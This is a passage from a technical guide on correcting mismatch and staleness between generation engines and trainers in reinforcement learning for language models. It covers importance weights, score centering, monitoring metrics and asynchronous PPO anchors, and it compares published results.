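With a fixed cap of 1.13, accuracy on the first model fell to 8.9%, far below its level before training. That cap affected 4.3% of tokens, about the same share as CIS, but it mainly reduced the weights of low-confidence tokens. A cap of 1 was equally bad. Adding a lower limit that raised small weights reduced accuracy further, to 6.0%. Small weights cause almost no variance (ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of it in a trained model), so raising them adds bias without any benefit. IcePop also changes small weights, but it sets them to zero, which they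 were already close to.

When weights vary too much, Li suggests tightening the thresholds, among other things. These experiments suggest doing so cautiously, since a fixed cap close to 1 can do far more damage than no correction.

### What to log

verl and SWIFT can log the mismatch without correcting for it. Li's sample monitoring code includes warning levels for most of the metrics:

| Metric | If the policies match | Li's warning level | How it can mislead |
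|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weight | 1 | Below 0.5 or above 2 | Its expected value is 1 even if the policies are far apart |
| Effective sample size | 1 | Below 0.3 | It looks healthy if the batch happens to contain no large weights |
| KL divergence per token | 0 | Above 0.1 in size | The average hides a few extreme tokens |
| Chi-squared per token | 0 | Above 1 | A handful of tokens determine it |
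| Share of answers masked | 0 | None | It can rise just because answers get longer |

Effective sample size is the easiest to misread. The most extreme sampler in the first table of importance weights picks answer A 1% of the time, while the current policy picks it 80% of the time. The true effective sample size is 0.016. But 37% of batches of 100 contain no A. In those batches, every weight is 0.20 and the formula gives 1, the highest possible value. The mean weight reveals the problem in this case, because it is also 0.20, well below its expected value of 1.

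Capping also makes the effective sample size look better. In a batch with one A, it is 0.016 with exact weights and 0.60 with weights capped at 2. The batch still lacks most of the information about A. Capping reduces the resulting variance but adds bias, which this metric doesn't measure. Li's guide doesn't make clear whether verl computes the metric from capped weights. Logging both versions, together with the share of weights above the cap, avoids the ambiguity.

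The effective sample size also depends on whether the program weights individual tokens or whole answers. For Qwen3-8B, the simplified model above gives 0.999 for tokens and 0.002 for 5,000-token answers. Similarly, verl computes "chi2_seq" from the product of the token ratios, while SWIFT uses their geometric mean, so SWIFT's value stays small even if verl's is very large.

For uncapped weights with a mean of 1, the effective sample size is $1/(1+\chi^2)$, so Li's two alarms measure the same thing with different thresholds. The chi-squared alarm triggers when the effective sample size falls below 0.5, before it reaches the 0.3 threshold of the effective-sample-size alarm.

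Li's warning level of 0.1 for KL divergence is too high to detect ordinary engine discrepancy. Ma and colleagues measured only 0.0015 per token on a mixture-of-experts model whose training collapsed without router replay, and Qiu and colleagues saw about 0.004 when they quantized the router too. Comparing the divergence with its values early in the run is probably more informative than using a fixed level. K3 is a safer estimate than the average of the plain log ratio because K3 is never negative, so positive and negative values can't cancel.

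Which two policies the program compares also matters. In the zero-mismatch study's run that used the trainer's probabilities, the KL divergence stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward fell by half. That metric compared $\pi_\theta$ with $\pi_{\text{prox}}$, both from the trainer, so it couldn't have detected a mismatch with the engine. An earlier signal came from $-(r-1)\hat{A}$, each token's contribution to the loss relative to a ratio of 1, averaged separately over positive and negative advantages. With vLLM, the two averages based on the trainer's probabilities moved apart, and the shift was larger for negative advantages. With VeXact, the trainer's and engine's versions were identical.

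A rising metric doesn't prove that the engine is at fault. Zhang and colleagues kept the mismatch at a safe level by lowering the learning rate, without changing the engine. Good values don't prove that the correction is right either, because all these metrics rely on the engine's logged probabilities. In the earlier example of an engine that logs probabilities without accounting for temperature, every metric in the table would look perfect.

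## Telling engine discrepancy from stale weights

The total ratio, $\pi_\theta/\mu$, shows how much the current policy and the behavior policy differ in the probability they assign to a token, but not why. The engine may compute probabilities differently from the trainer, or the trainer may have updated its weights since the engine generated the text. The cause matters because copying the trainer's weights to the engine fixes stale weights but not differences in how the two compute probabilities.

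To separate the two, the trainer has to compute the token's probability with the weights that generated the text. Call this probability $\pi_{\text{gen}}$. Then

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{gen}}}{\mu}}_{\text{discrepancy}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{gen}}}}_{\text{staleness}}.$$

The discrepancy factor compares two programs at the same weights, and the staleness factor compares two sets of weights in the same program.

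The earlier example token had $\mu = 0.20$ and $\pi_\theta = 0.28$. If $\pi_{\text{gen}} = 0.21$, the discrepancy factor is 0.21/0.20 = 1.05, the staleness factor is 0.28/0.21 ≈ 1.33, and their product is the total ratio of 1.40. If $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ were 0.27 instead, the total would still be 1.40, but nearly all of it would come from engine discrepancy.

The behavior weight, 0.25/0.20 = 1.25, is the engine discrepancy of 1.05 times a factor of 1.19 from updates on earlier batches. It measures the discrepancy alone only if the engine had the trainer's latest weights, because then $\pi_{\text{prox}} = \pi_{\text{gen}}$.

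The two factors can also partly cancel when multiplied. A discrepancy factor of 0.6 and a staleness factor of 3 give 1.8, which is under a cap of 2 even though both factors are far from 1. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* warns that without $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ the two corrections become entangled and their clipping and masking thresholds interfere with each other.

### Why both factors have to be near 1

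If the reward is for a whole answer, the exact importance weight is the product of the token ratios. Write each ratio as $1+\delta_t$:

$$\prod_t (1+\delta_t) = 1 + \sum_t \delta_t + \sum_{i<j}\delta_i\delta_j + \dots$$

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* that keeping only the first two terms gives an objective with the same gradient as the usual token-level loss. The token-level loss is therefore a first-order approximation to the objective people care about.

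The approximation can be poor even when each token's ratio is close to 1, because the neglected ratios multiply over a long answer. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, the exact weight is about 2.72, while the token-level weight is 1.001. Real ratios partly cancel, but longer answers still need ratios closer to 1. In practice, the discrepancy and staleness factors both have to be close to 1. Strictly, only their product does, but errors with unrelated causes cancel only by accident.

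Zheng and colleagues tested this on a mixture-of-experts model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, using math problems with checked answers, an FP8 engine and a BF16 trainer. They weighted each token by the total ratio, capped at 5, and clipped around the trainer's probabilities from before the first update. The engine had fresh weights at the start of each batch, so $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ and $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ were the same.

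With one update per batch, the staleness factor is 1 and the weight corrects only for the engine. Removing it made training collapse quickly. Replaying the engine's expert choices reduced the discrepancy but didn't improve the scores, and without the weight those runs collapsed too. Ma and colleagues, however, found that replay kept such a run stable. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Ma's runs were too short, at 180 steps, and that their BF16 engine made the test easier. They also point out that replay changes what training optimizes, because the trainer improves a model with forced expert choices instead of one that picks its own.

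With two or four updates per batch, runs without clipping or without replay collapsed early. Clipping was therefore unnecessary while the staleness factor was 1 but essential once it differed from 1. Replaying the trainer's own earlier choices worked better than replaying the engine's with two updates, but worse with four or eight. Stable runs reached similar peak scores regardless of the number of updates per batch.

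### How the two gaps develop

Li and colleagues ran the frozen-engine experiment described earlier as part of a larger comparison, in which they measured both factors throughout training. They also ran an engine with fresh weights quantized to FP8, and another with frozen weights quantized the same way. They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown for 40 steps, three times per configuration, with 64 prompts and eight answers per prompt at each step.

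Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of a numerical discrepancy and a policy lag, both in nats (the unit of natural logarithms; 0.02 nats is a ratio of about 1.02). With the quantized engine, the discrepancy stayed near 0.02 nats per token throughout. With the frozen BF16 engine, it stayed below 0.001 while the lag grew roughly a hundredfold. When the engine was both frozen and quantized, the discrepancy was the same size as with quantization alone, and by step 40 the lag was the same size as with freezing alone.

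The lag grows because the trainer moves. If $\Delta$ is the change in the weights since generation, a token's lag is roughly $\Delta^\top\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. This averages to zero over the engine's tokens, so the mean lag comes from the next order:

$$\text{mean lag} = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{gen}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F\Delta.$$

$F$ is the matrix that defines the natural gradient. Doubling the distance in a given direction quadruples the mean lag. Up to step 20 in the 0.6-billion-parameter runs, the mean lag stayed between 110 and 150 times the squared distance, whichever correction the researchers used.

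A large gap isn't necessarily harmful. The quantized engine's discrepancy added up to 8.9 nats over a long answer, but score centering, the correction described next, kept the gradient bias within the noise. With the frozen engine, the summed lag reached about the same size near step 12, when score centering started to fail.

### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a small, constant discrepancy can ruin a run. Let $z_t = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, which statisticians call the score. In a given context, the average policy-gradient update on the engine's tokens splits into two parts:

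$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\hat{A}\,z] = \mathbb{E}_\mu[\hat{A}]\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[z] + \text{Cov}_\mu(\hat{A},\,z).$$

Only the covariance depends on which tokens led to which rewards. The other part should be zero, because the average score over a policy's own samples is always zero. But the engine's samples come from a slightly different distribution, and $\mathbb{E}_\mu[z] = -\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. Where the average advantage is positive, this part pulls the trainer toward the engine's distribution, and where it is negative, it pushes the trainer away. (Marek and Ryabinin call it "drift", which has nothing to do with drift from the reference policy.)

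Suppose the trainer gives answer A a probability of 0.80 and the engine gives it 0.78. Both possible answers, A and B, have an advantage of +1, so there is nothing to learn. The score with respect to the log odds of A is 0.2 when A is sampled and −0.8 when B is sampled. It averages zero over the trainer's own samples, but over the engine's it averages 0.78 × 0.2 − 0.22 × 0.8 = −0.02, so the update lowers A's probability. The system then copies the new weights to the engine, but the engine's numerics again make A less likely than it is under the trainer, so later updates keep lowering A's probability.

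A fixed target would do less harm, because the trainer would eventually reach it. That would explain why fine-tuning on text from a completely different model is stable while reinforcement learning can fail because of rounding errors. Marek and Ryabinin tested this by slightly perturbing the sampler's weights. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no centering, training was stable if the sampler never changed, but online training was less stable than with any other reward scheme they tried.

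Subtracting the group mean, as GRPO does, reduces the pull but doesn't remove it. The advantages average to zero over the group, but the expected advantage is positive halfway through a correct solution and negative after a mistake. A value function that predicted the expected reward at every token would remove the pull. Classic PPO-style RLHF has a value network, so it may suffer less than GRPO if the network's predictions are good, though none of the experiments here tests this.

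Score centering subtracts the average score over the engine's samples, so the update uses $\hat{A}\,(z_t - \mathbb{E}_\mu[z])$. In the example, the scores become 0.22 and −0.78, which average to zero over those samples. The subtracted term is the same whichever token the engine draws, so it doesn't have the rare, very large values that make importance weights noisy.

This approach requires the engine's probabilities for every possible next token. For a batch of 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens each from a Qwen3 model, those would fill about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin therefore log probabilities for only the 128 most likely tokens and use the trainer's rescaled probabilities for the rest. This worked as well as the full distribution in all their settings. The overhead was under 1% in their own software, but in the vLLM setup of Li and colleagues, generation time doubled and each step went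 from 53 to 62 seconds.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the benefit depended on how badly quantization distorted the engine:

| Engine | No correction | TIS | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | Stable, 58% training accuracy | Similar | Similar |
| FP4 cache of earlier tokens | Collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
| INT8, with an INT4 cache | Below 5% | 12% | 30% |

Marek and Ryabinin deliberately made the mismatch severe to stand in for longer runs with a milder mismatch, and they limited answers to 1,024 tokens. These runs give no reason to prefer centering to TIS, or to no correction at all, with the ordinary FP8 engine.

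Centering is a poor fix for stale weights. It removes the pull, but the remaining covariance is still an average over the engine's tokens. In the earlier example, the current policy picks answer A, which has reward 1, 80% of the time, and the sampler picks it 50% of the time. The correct gradient with respect to the log odds of A is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which is also what importance weighting gives. Centering gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is further from the correct value than the 0.10 we get with no correction.

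The two corrections can be combined. The program first weights each score by a capped ratio, then subtracts the engine's average of the weighted scores. That average would be zero with exact weights, but the cap makes it nonzero. Subtracting it removes the pull that the cap reintroduced.

The 40-step runs of Li and colleagues on Qwen3-0.6B show the same dependence on the source. Each cell gives the KL divergence from a run on fresh data, as a multiple of the noise floor, and then test accuracy:

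| Correction | Quantized | Frozen | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7, 26.4% | 345, 0.2% | 107, 0.2% |
| TIS | 0.7, 43.2% | 4.5, 20.9% | 3.9, 27.1% |
| Score centering | 0.8, 46.5% | 31.7, 12.2% | 28.1, 18.4% |
| TIS with centering | 1.1, 46.0% | 2.1, 32.0% | 2.6, 30.5% |

Training on fresh data gave 46.5%. Any of the three corrections is good enough with the quantized engine, but centering alone fails with the frozen engine, where the combination does best.

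### How lag amplifies itself

A correction that handles a constant gap fails on a growing one because training on stale text widens the gap further. Suppose a token leads to bad answers, and training has halved its probability since the engine generated the text. Fresh text would contain the token half as often, but stale text still contains it at the old rate, so the trainer pushes its probability down twice as hard as it should. This increases the lag, and the next update is even further off. Giving the token an importance weight of 0.5 would prevent this.

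The error is reversed for tokens that lead to good answers. Their probability has risen, so stale text contains too few of them and the trainer raises them too slowly. The runaway should therefore come from tokens with negative advantages. With score centering, the mean lag at step 20 was −0.66 nats on those tokens and −0.37 on tokens with positive advantages. With importance weighting, the mean lag was about the same for both groups.

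To first order, the bias that a correction leaves is proportional to the distance the trainer has moved, $b_k \approx -M\Delta_k$, where the matrix $M$ depends on the correction. One step with learning rate $\eta$ and correct gradient $g_k$ then gives

$$\Delta_{k+1} \approx \Delta_k + \eta\,g_k - \eta M\Delta_k.$$

In a direction where $M$ has a negative eigenvalue, each step enlarges the distance already covered. If the enlargement were 10% per step, the trainer would move about 11 times as far in 40 steps as it would from the gradients alone. Refreshing the engine every 8 steps resets $\Delta$ to zero, and over 8 steps the trainer would move only 43% farther than it would from the gradients alone.

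Li and colleagues measured the bias by comparing the corrected gradient with one from fresh data. With score centering, the bias grew in proportion to the distance and reached 2.5 times the gradient noise by step 40, while with importance weighting it stayed within the noise. They also repeated the runs at half the learning rate and fitted score centering's excess movement against learning rate times steps. All six fits had a positive quadratic term, as expected from the loop, whereas a bias that didn't depend on the distance would make the movement grow linearly.

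The linear theory describes only the start of the process. At step 20, the predicted bias for score centering pointed in roughly the same direction as the measured bias (cosine 0.55) but was 136 times too large. By step 40, the cosine had fallen to 0.16.

Some amplification probably happens with quantization too, even with fresh weights, which makes the contrast with staleness less clear. A constant push would move the weights in proportion to the number of steps, so the KL divergence would roughly quadruple from step 20 to step 40. In the quantized run without a correction, the divergence rose from 1.6 to 12.7 times the noise floor, an eightfold increase relative to the floor, which presumably rose too. Amplification would also fit the growing gap that Zhang and colleagues saw in longer runs.

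### When importance weights stop working

Importance weighting breaks the loop only while the weights are fairly even. On Qwen3-1.7B, which had larger updates, the effective sample size of the token ratios fell below one half at step 11. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) rose above the noise floor at the same step and reached 152 times the floor by step 30. The bias returned because too many tokens then had ratios above the cap.

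The mean lag gives a late warning. If the lag had a normal distribution with mean $m$, the effective sample size would be $e^{2m}$, which falls to one half at a mean lag of −0.35 nats. It actually fell to one half at −0.15 nats, three steps earlier than the formula predicts, because a few tokens had very large ratios. Li and colleagues compute the effective sample size over individual tokens, so their threshold does not apply to whole-answer weights, which become uneven much sooner.

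Their combined method, the discrepancy–lag correction (DLC), treats the two factors separately:

1. The trainer runs the answers through the generating weights to get $\pi_{\text{gen}}$.
2. The loss uses the staleness factor, $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{gen}}$, with PPO's clip around $\pi_{\text{gen}}$.
3. Centering removes the pull that the discrepancy causes.
4. When the effective sample size of the staleness factor falls below one half, the system copies the trainer's weights to the engine.

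In this method, the generating weights are also the clipping anchor, as in standard PPO, and centering replaces the part of the behavior weight that corrects for numerics. The results with a frozen engine on Qwen3-1.7B were:

| Correction | Divergence at step 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 33.4% |
| Fresh data | 1.0 | 57.6% |
| Score centering | 7.6 | 15.9% |
| TIS | 115 | 0.5% |
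| TIS, with a refresh at the same threshold | 2.6 | 36.6% |
| DLC | 0.6 | 51.9% |

(The figure of 36.6% is an average over three runs, one of which collapsed.)

Much of the benefit comes from refreshing the engine, which each DLC run did once in 40 steps. Without the refresh, two of three runs ended below their starting accuracy and produced answers of about 26 tokens. The KL divergence didn't reveal this because the researchers computed it on the engine's text, and the model had changed in contexts that the engine rarely produced. Only text from the trained model showed the change. Importance weights and clipping can't fix this problem either, since they act only on tokens that the engine sampled.

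The evidence for DLC over simpler methods is weaker than it appears in the table. The strongest competitor, TIS with centering, is missing from the 1.7-billion-parameter runs. On the smaller model, the two methods were nearly equal, with DLC at 31.7% and TIS with centering at 32.0%. In single runs on Qwen3-8B, DLC reached 49.6% and TIS with centering reached 51.8%. The threshold of one half also comes mostly from the 1.7-billion-parameter model, on which DLC then did best.

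In a more realistic run on Qwen3-1.7B, the engine received new weights after every step, and its tokens were on average 2.85 versions old. DLC reached 55.9% accuracy and plain TIS 52.9%, but each step took 80 seconds with DLC, compared with 44 with TIS. Without correction, accuracy fell to zero even at this modest lag.

These results come from one arithmetic puzzle with a checked reward, answers of at most 377 tokens, 64 test problems and 40 training steps. A discrepancy that is constant for 40 steps may change over 400, and errors in earlier context matter more in longer answers. The split is exact at any scale, but both the claim that the discrepancy stays fixed and the thresholds for acting on the lag still need testing on larger models and in RLHF.

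### The PPO result under staleness

PPO failed with the frozen engine, at 699 times the noise floor, compared with 534 without its clip. This result doesn't directly test decoupled PPO, which also clips around a recent policy, because Li and colleagues didn't run it.

Their PPO computed the clipped ratio against the trainer's weights from just before each batch and took four updates per batch. According to their list of per-token gradients, it had no behavior weight. Every ratio was 1 on the first update of each batch, so that update used an uncorrected policy gradient. Hilton and colleagues had found this combination unstable in video games, where adding the behavior weight made training stable.

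The gap between 699 and 534 is also weak evidence that the clip did harm, because both versions ended at 0% accuracy and averaging the same runs in another way gives 804 and 718. The clip worked well with the quantized engine, whose weights were fresh. It reduced the divergence from 336 times the floor to 14.3 times, about the same as a policy gradient with a single update per batch.

Li and colleagues attribute PPO's failure to the position of the anchor. But DLC, which moves the anchor to the generating weights, also puts the whole lag into the importance ratio that multiplies the gradient, so it differs from PPO in both the anchor and the ratio. TIS has no anchor and still did far better than PPO, so decoupled PPO would probably have avoided the early collapse too. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it would probably have failed, as TIS did, once the importance ratios became too uneven.

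Marek and Ryabinin got the opposite result. Their PPO training collapsed with a quantized engine but not with one that they refreshed only every 64 steps. Li and colleagues explain this by assuming that the clipped ratio in that PPO contained the lag but not the discrepancy. However, Marek and Ryabinin computed all their ratios from the engine's logged probabilities, so the ratio was $\pi_\theta/\mu$ and contained both. Because they took one update per batch, the ratio contained only the discrepancy when the quantized engine was freshly updated. The clip then removed tokens merely because the engine and the trainer assigned them different probabilities, which alone may explain the collapse.

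### Staleness times learning rate

An engine that is 16 updates behind is a bigger problem if each update is large. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both quantities. They trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checked answers, using GRPO with its usual clip and no further correction for staleness. They refreshed the engine every $S$ updates and kept the learning rate $\eta$ constant. Both models collapsed after the same number of updates:

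| Learning rate | $S = 8$ | $S = 16$ | $S = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends on the product $S\eta$. Every run with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less was stable, and every run at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. A later run of the larger model at 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ was still stable after about 1,400 updates. Doubling the time between refreshes therefore means roughly halving the learning rate to keep a run stable.

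The learning rate alone determines when an unstable run collapses. The number of updates before collapse, multiplied by the learning rate, was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ in every case. Lowering the learning rate without crossing the stability boundary therefore only postpones the collapse, and the reward may rise for a long time first. Monitoring the gradients doesn't help much either, because near the boundary successive gradients became strongly aligned only shortly before the reward fell.

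The agreement looks exact partly because Song and colleagues could date a collapse only to the nearest refresh. Most settings had a single seed, although three seeds at $S = 32$ gave identical results for the 3-billion-parameter model. Qwen3-8B, trained only at $S = 16$, also collapsed at a constant product of updates and learning rate, but that product was twice as large. The constants have to be measured again for each model and setup, and these results don't show how far a behavior weight or centering would move the boundary.

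A similar feedback loop could explain the boundary. The distance the weights travel between refreshes and the bias from staleness are both at most proportional to $S\eta$. If the bias reinforces recent movement strongly enough, the trainer keeps moving in the same direction even after a refresh. Adam normalizes the size of its steps, so the weights move at a roughly constant speed per unit of learning rate, and the run fails after they cover a fixed distance. Song and colleagues didn't measure the distance or the sign of the bias, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

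Even $S\eta$ is only a proxy for how much the policy has changed, and a fully asynchronous system may have no single $S$, because the engine can receive new weights partway through an answer. Suppose it writes the first half with version 10 and the second half with version 12, and the trainer uses the answer at version 15. The average lag is four versions, one from generation and three from waiting in the queue. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to decide which answers to discard. Discarding by age alone would mostly remove long answers, which tend to come from harder problems, so the paper also measures how much the log probabilities of the text already written have changed. An answer can span several versions while its tokens' probabilities barely change, in which case its staleness factors stay close to 1.

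## Choosing the proximal policy when training is asynchronous

In synchronous training, the trainer can't start until the engine has finished the longest answer in the batch, which for a reasoning model may be tens of thousands of tokens long. Asynchronous training avoids this wait by running generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs. The trainer then nearly always learns from text generated with older weights, and the designer has to choose which policy the updated policy should stay close to.

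Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used decoupled PPO to train reasoning models in *AReaL*, an asynchronous system. After each training step, the generation engine pauses all unfinished answers, loads the new weights, recomputes its stored intermediate results for the text so far, and continues from the same token. Different parts of a single answer can therefore come from different versions of the model.

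Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 250 steps took 14.8 hours asynchronously and 41.0 hours with a synchronous version of the same software, which gives the paper's headline speedup of 2.77. The scores on AIME 2024 were nearly identical, at 42.2 and 42.0 respectively. The speedup over verl, which took 33.6 hours, is about 2.3.

The system limits staleness by controlling when new answers may start. If $N$ is the number of answers started so far, $B$ the number per batch, $i$ the trainer's current version and $\eta$ the maximum staleness, it requires

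$$\left\lfloor\frac{N-1}{B}\right\rfloor \le i + \eta.$$

Suppose each batch has 1,000 answers, the trainer is at version 5 and the limit is 4. The engine may then start answers until the total reaches 10,000. The trainer uses the last of these at version 9, four versions after the engine started them.

Allowing a little staleness gives most of the speedup. In a small test on eight GPUs, raising the staleness limit from 0 to 1 increased throughput by 76%, and raising it from 1 to 16 added only another 9%. Larger clusters and longer answers may need a higher limit.

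All the training runs below use automatically scored tasks. In RLHF, the choice of proximal policy would probably matter less because of the usual penalty for diverging from the reference policy.

### One behavior policy from several versions

PPO assumes that a single policy generated the data. Fu and colleagues prove that an answer generated by several versions of the policy still satisfies this assumption. A policy assigns probabilities to the next token given the text so far, and that text is different at every position in an answer, so a single policy can match different versions at different positions. Suppose version 10 generated the first 500 tokens and version 12 generated the rest. Let $\mu$ be the policy that matches version 10 for the first 500 tokens and version 12 afterward. Sampling the whole answer from $\mu$ is then equivalent to switching from version 10 to version 12 after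 token 500.

The result is modest but useful: the trainer needs only the probability the engine logged for each token, whichever version produced it. The proposition covers one answer at a time. Two answers to the same prompt can start with the same words but come from different versions, so no simple switch between versions describes the whole batch, but the logged probabilities are still the right denominators for each answer.

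### The batch anchor and its staleness test

AReaL uses the decoupled objective from earlier sections, and its published formula doesn't cap the behavior weight. Its proximal policy is the policy just before each training step, which consists of four minibatches. Fu and colleagues argue that using the behavior policy instead would pull the model back toward older, worse versions. They rejected the moving average that Hilton and colleagues had used as too resource-intensive for large reasoning models.

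They then varied the maximum staleness and compared this objective with standard PPO, on mathematics problems and with the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Maximum staleness | AIME 2024, standard | AIME 2024, decoupled | MATH 500, standard | MATH 500, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | – | 89.2 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 | 66.9 | 89.5 |
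| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 | 87.8 | 89.2 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 | 87.1 | 88.1 |

Staleness here counts training steps of four minibatches, so a limit of 4 allows about 16 gradient steps between generation and use.

The most striking result, at a staleness of 4, is probably the least representative. In that row, standard PPO ended below the untrained model, which scored 29.3 on AIME and 84.3 on MATH 500. Standard PPO did much better at 8 and 16, so staleness alone can't explain the collapse. Each setting had one run with the same random seed, and this run may have been unlucky. The decoupled objective leads in every row, which is good evidence for it, but its lead on AIME in the other rows is only 0.3 to 5.3 points, so the typical benefit is far smaller than the 19 points seen at a staleness of 4.

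Decoupling also doesn't make staleness free. With no limit, the decoupled run lost about five points on AIME relative to fresh data.

### The missing trainer probabilities

The proposition about mixed versions concerns the engine's probabilities. To separate engine discrepancy from staleness, the trainer also needs $\pi_{\text{gen}}$, its own probability under the weights that generated the answer. Those weights may be gone by the time the answer arrives. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* raises this objection to decoupled losses in asynchronous systems. If versions 10 and 12 each generated part of an answer that arrives at version 15, the trainer would need both old sets of weights to compute $\pi_{\text{gen}}$.

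The objection doesn't affect the basic gradient, because the proximal policy cancels out for any token that neither the cap nor the clip affects. The problem arises when an implementation limits the two factors separately.

Suppose a program filters out engine errors by dropping tokens whose behavior weight is outside 0.99 to 1.01. The engine and the trainer both gave a token a probability of 0.200 when it was generated, and later updates raised that probability to 0.206. With the batch anchor, the behavior weight is 0.206/0.200 = 1.03, so the filter drops the token even though the change came from training, not an engine error. With $\pi_{\text{gen}}$, the weight would be 1 and the filter would keep the token.

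A program can recover the missing probabilities, approximate them, or do without them:

| Anchor | Cost | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at the start of the batch | One more pass over the batch | Separation of discrepancy from staleness |
| Generating weights, from saved snapshots | Memory, reloading and a pass for each version | A recent anchor |
| Generating weights, in a separate model | GPUs reserved for that model | A recent anchor |
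| Generating weights, by interrupting generation | A pause before every update | A recent anchor |
| Moving average of the weights | One more copy of the model and a pass | Exact separation |
| Interpolation between $\mu$ and $\pi_\theta$ | Almost none | An independent anchor |
| The engine's logged probabilities | None | Separation and a recent anchor |

The third way to recover $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ uses the trainer's old weights just before an update overwrites them. The system collects all the unfinished answers, computes the trainer's probabilities for the text so far, and only then updates the model and resumes generation. This requires no stored copies of old weights, but the engine is idle during the extra pass.

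The loss of a recent anchor in three of the rows is a choice. A program could use $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ to filter engine errors and the batch anchor to limit the update:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu} = \frac{\pi_{\text{gen}}}{\mu}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{gen}}}\times\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}.$$

It would need a pass for each. The experiments below instead use $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ for both purposes.

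### What exact recovery gains and costs

*Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* compares four anchors on Qwen3-4B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The models learned to complete tasks with tools, from text at most three versions old. The tests were two benchmarks of interactive tasks, τ²-Bench and VitaBench. Each cell gives the average success rate of the 4B model and then that of the 30B model:

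| Anchor | τ²-Bench retail | τ²-Bench airline | τ²-Bench telecom | VitaBench in-store | VitaBench delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the batch | 64.0, 65.4 | 53.5, 57.0 | 40.0, 44.8 | 19.8, 18.3 | 19.6, 25.9 |
| Interpolation | 64.4, 65.8 | 54.0, 53.5 | 37.5, 44.0 | 22.4, 31.5 | 19.1, 20.7 |
| Moving average | 65.7, 67.8 | 54.0, 60.0 | 42.5, 45.0 | 25.0, 33.4 | 25.9, 28.5 |
| Generating weights | 66.2, 69.7 | 56.0, 59.0 | 42.5, 45.0 | 28.9, 34.6 | 27.3, 30.7 |

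The generating weights do best or tie for best in nine of ten comparisons, and the moving average usually comes close. The differences are large on VitaBench and small on τ²-Bench. There are no error bars, so the small ones could be noise. (The moving average's delivery score for the 4B model, 25.88 before rounding, is also the batch anchor's score for the 30B model, and so is the success rate when either of two attempts counts. One pair may be a copying error.)

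These results are compatible with AReaL's argument for a recent anchor, even though the oldest anchor performed best. The text was at most three versions old, so even the weights that generated it were fairly recent.

The batch anchor was also at a disadvantage because the researchers avoided reusing batches where they could, to isolate the staleness that comes from asynchronous generation. With one gradient step per batch, clipping around the batch anchor never takes effect, whereas clipping around the other anchors does, because they lag behind the current policy. Part of the gap between 19.6 and 25.9 may therefore come simply from having clipping that limits the update.

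Exact recovery takes a lot of memory and time. Five saved snapshots took up 40 GB of memory for the smaller model and 76 GB for the larger. One table in the paper lists the extra time as 25 and 150 seconds, while a more detailed measurement gives 95 and 178 seconds per training step. These figures differ too much to treat either set as precise, but for the larger model the pass through the old weights alone took 147 seconds. Both runs in the detailed measurement crashed, after 77 and 11 measured steps, and the logs don't show whether the snapshots were the cause.

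A separate model can compute the old probabilities while the trainer updates the main model. Whether this saves time depends on how the system divides the GPUs. One division shortened the training stage from 305 to 284 seconds, and another lengthened it from 237 to 254 seconds.

The two limits still need tuning even when the probabilities are exact. With a looser limit on engine discrepancy, the 4B model learned faster at first, but training was more likely to become unstable later. The limits also affect each other, because a token that one of them removes never reaches the other.

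### A moving average with resets

The moving average adds less overhead. The paper reports 8 extra seconds for the 4B model and 34 for the 30B model, plus memory for one stored copy. The extra time depends on the number of minibatches, since each needs its own pass, and a run with a single step per batch needs only one. These figures therefore do not necessarily contradict the view of Fu and colleagues that a moving average adds too much overhead.

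The method sets the decay rate from the width $W$ of the window of versions that can appear in a batch:

$$\beta_{\text{prox}} = \frac{W}{W+2}.$$

The average age of the weights is then $W/2$, the middle of the window. For three versions, the formula gives 0.6. The paper's preferred value, 0.75, gives an average age of three updates. This puts the anchor at the old end of the window, unless a version spans more than one update.

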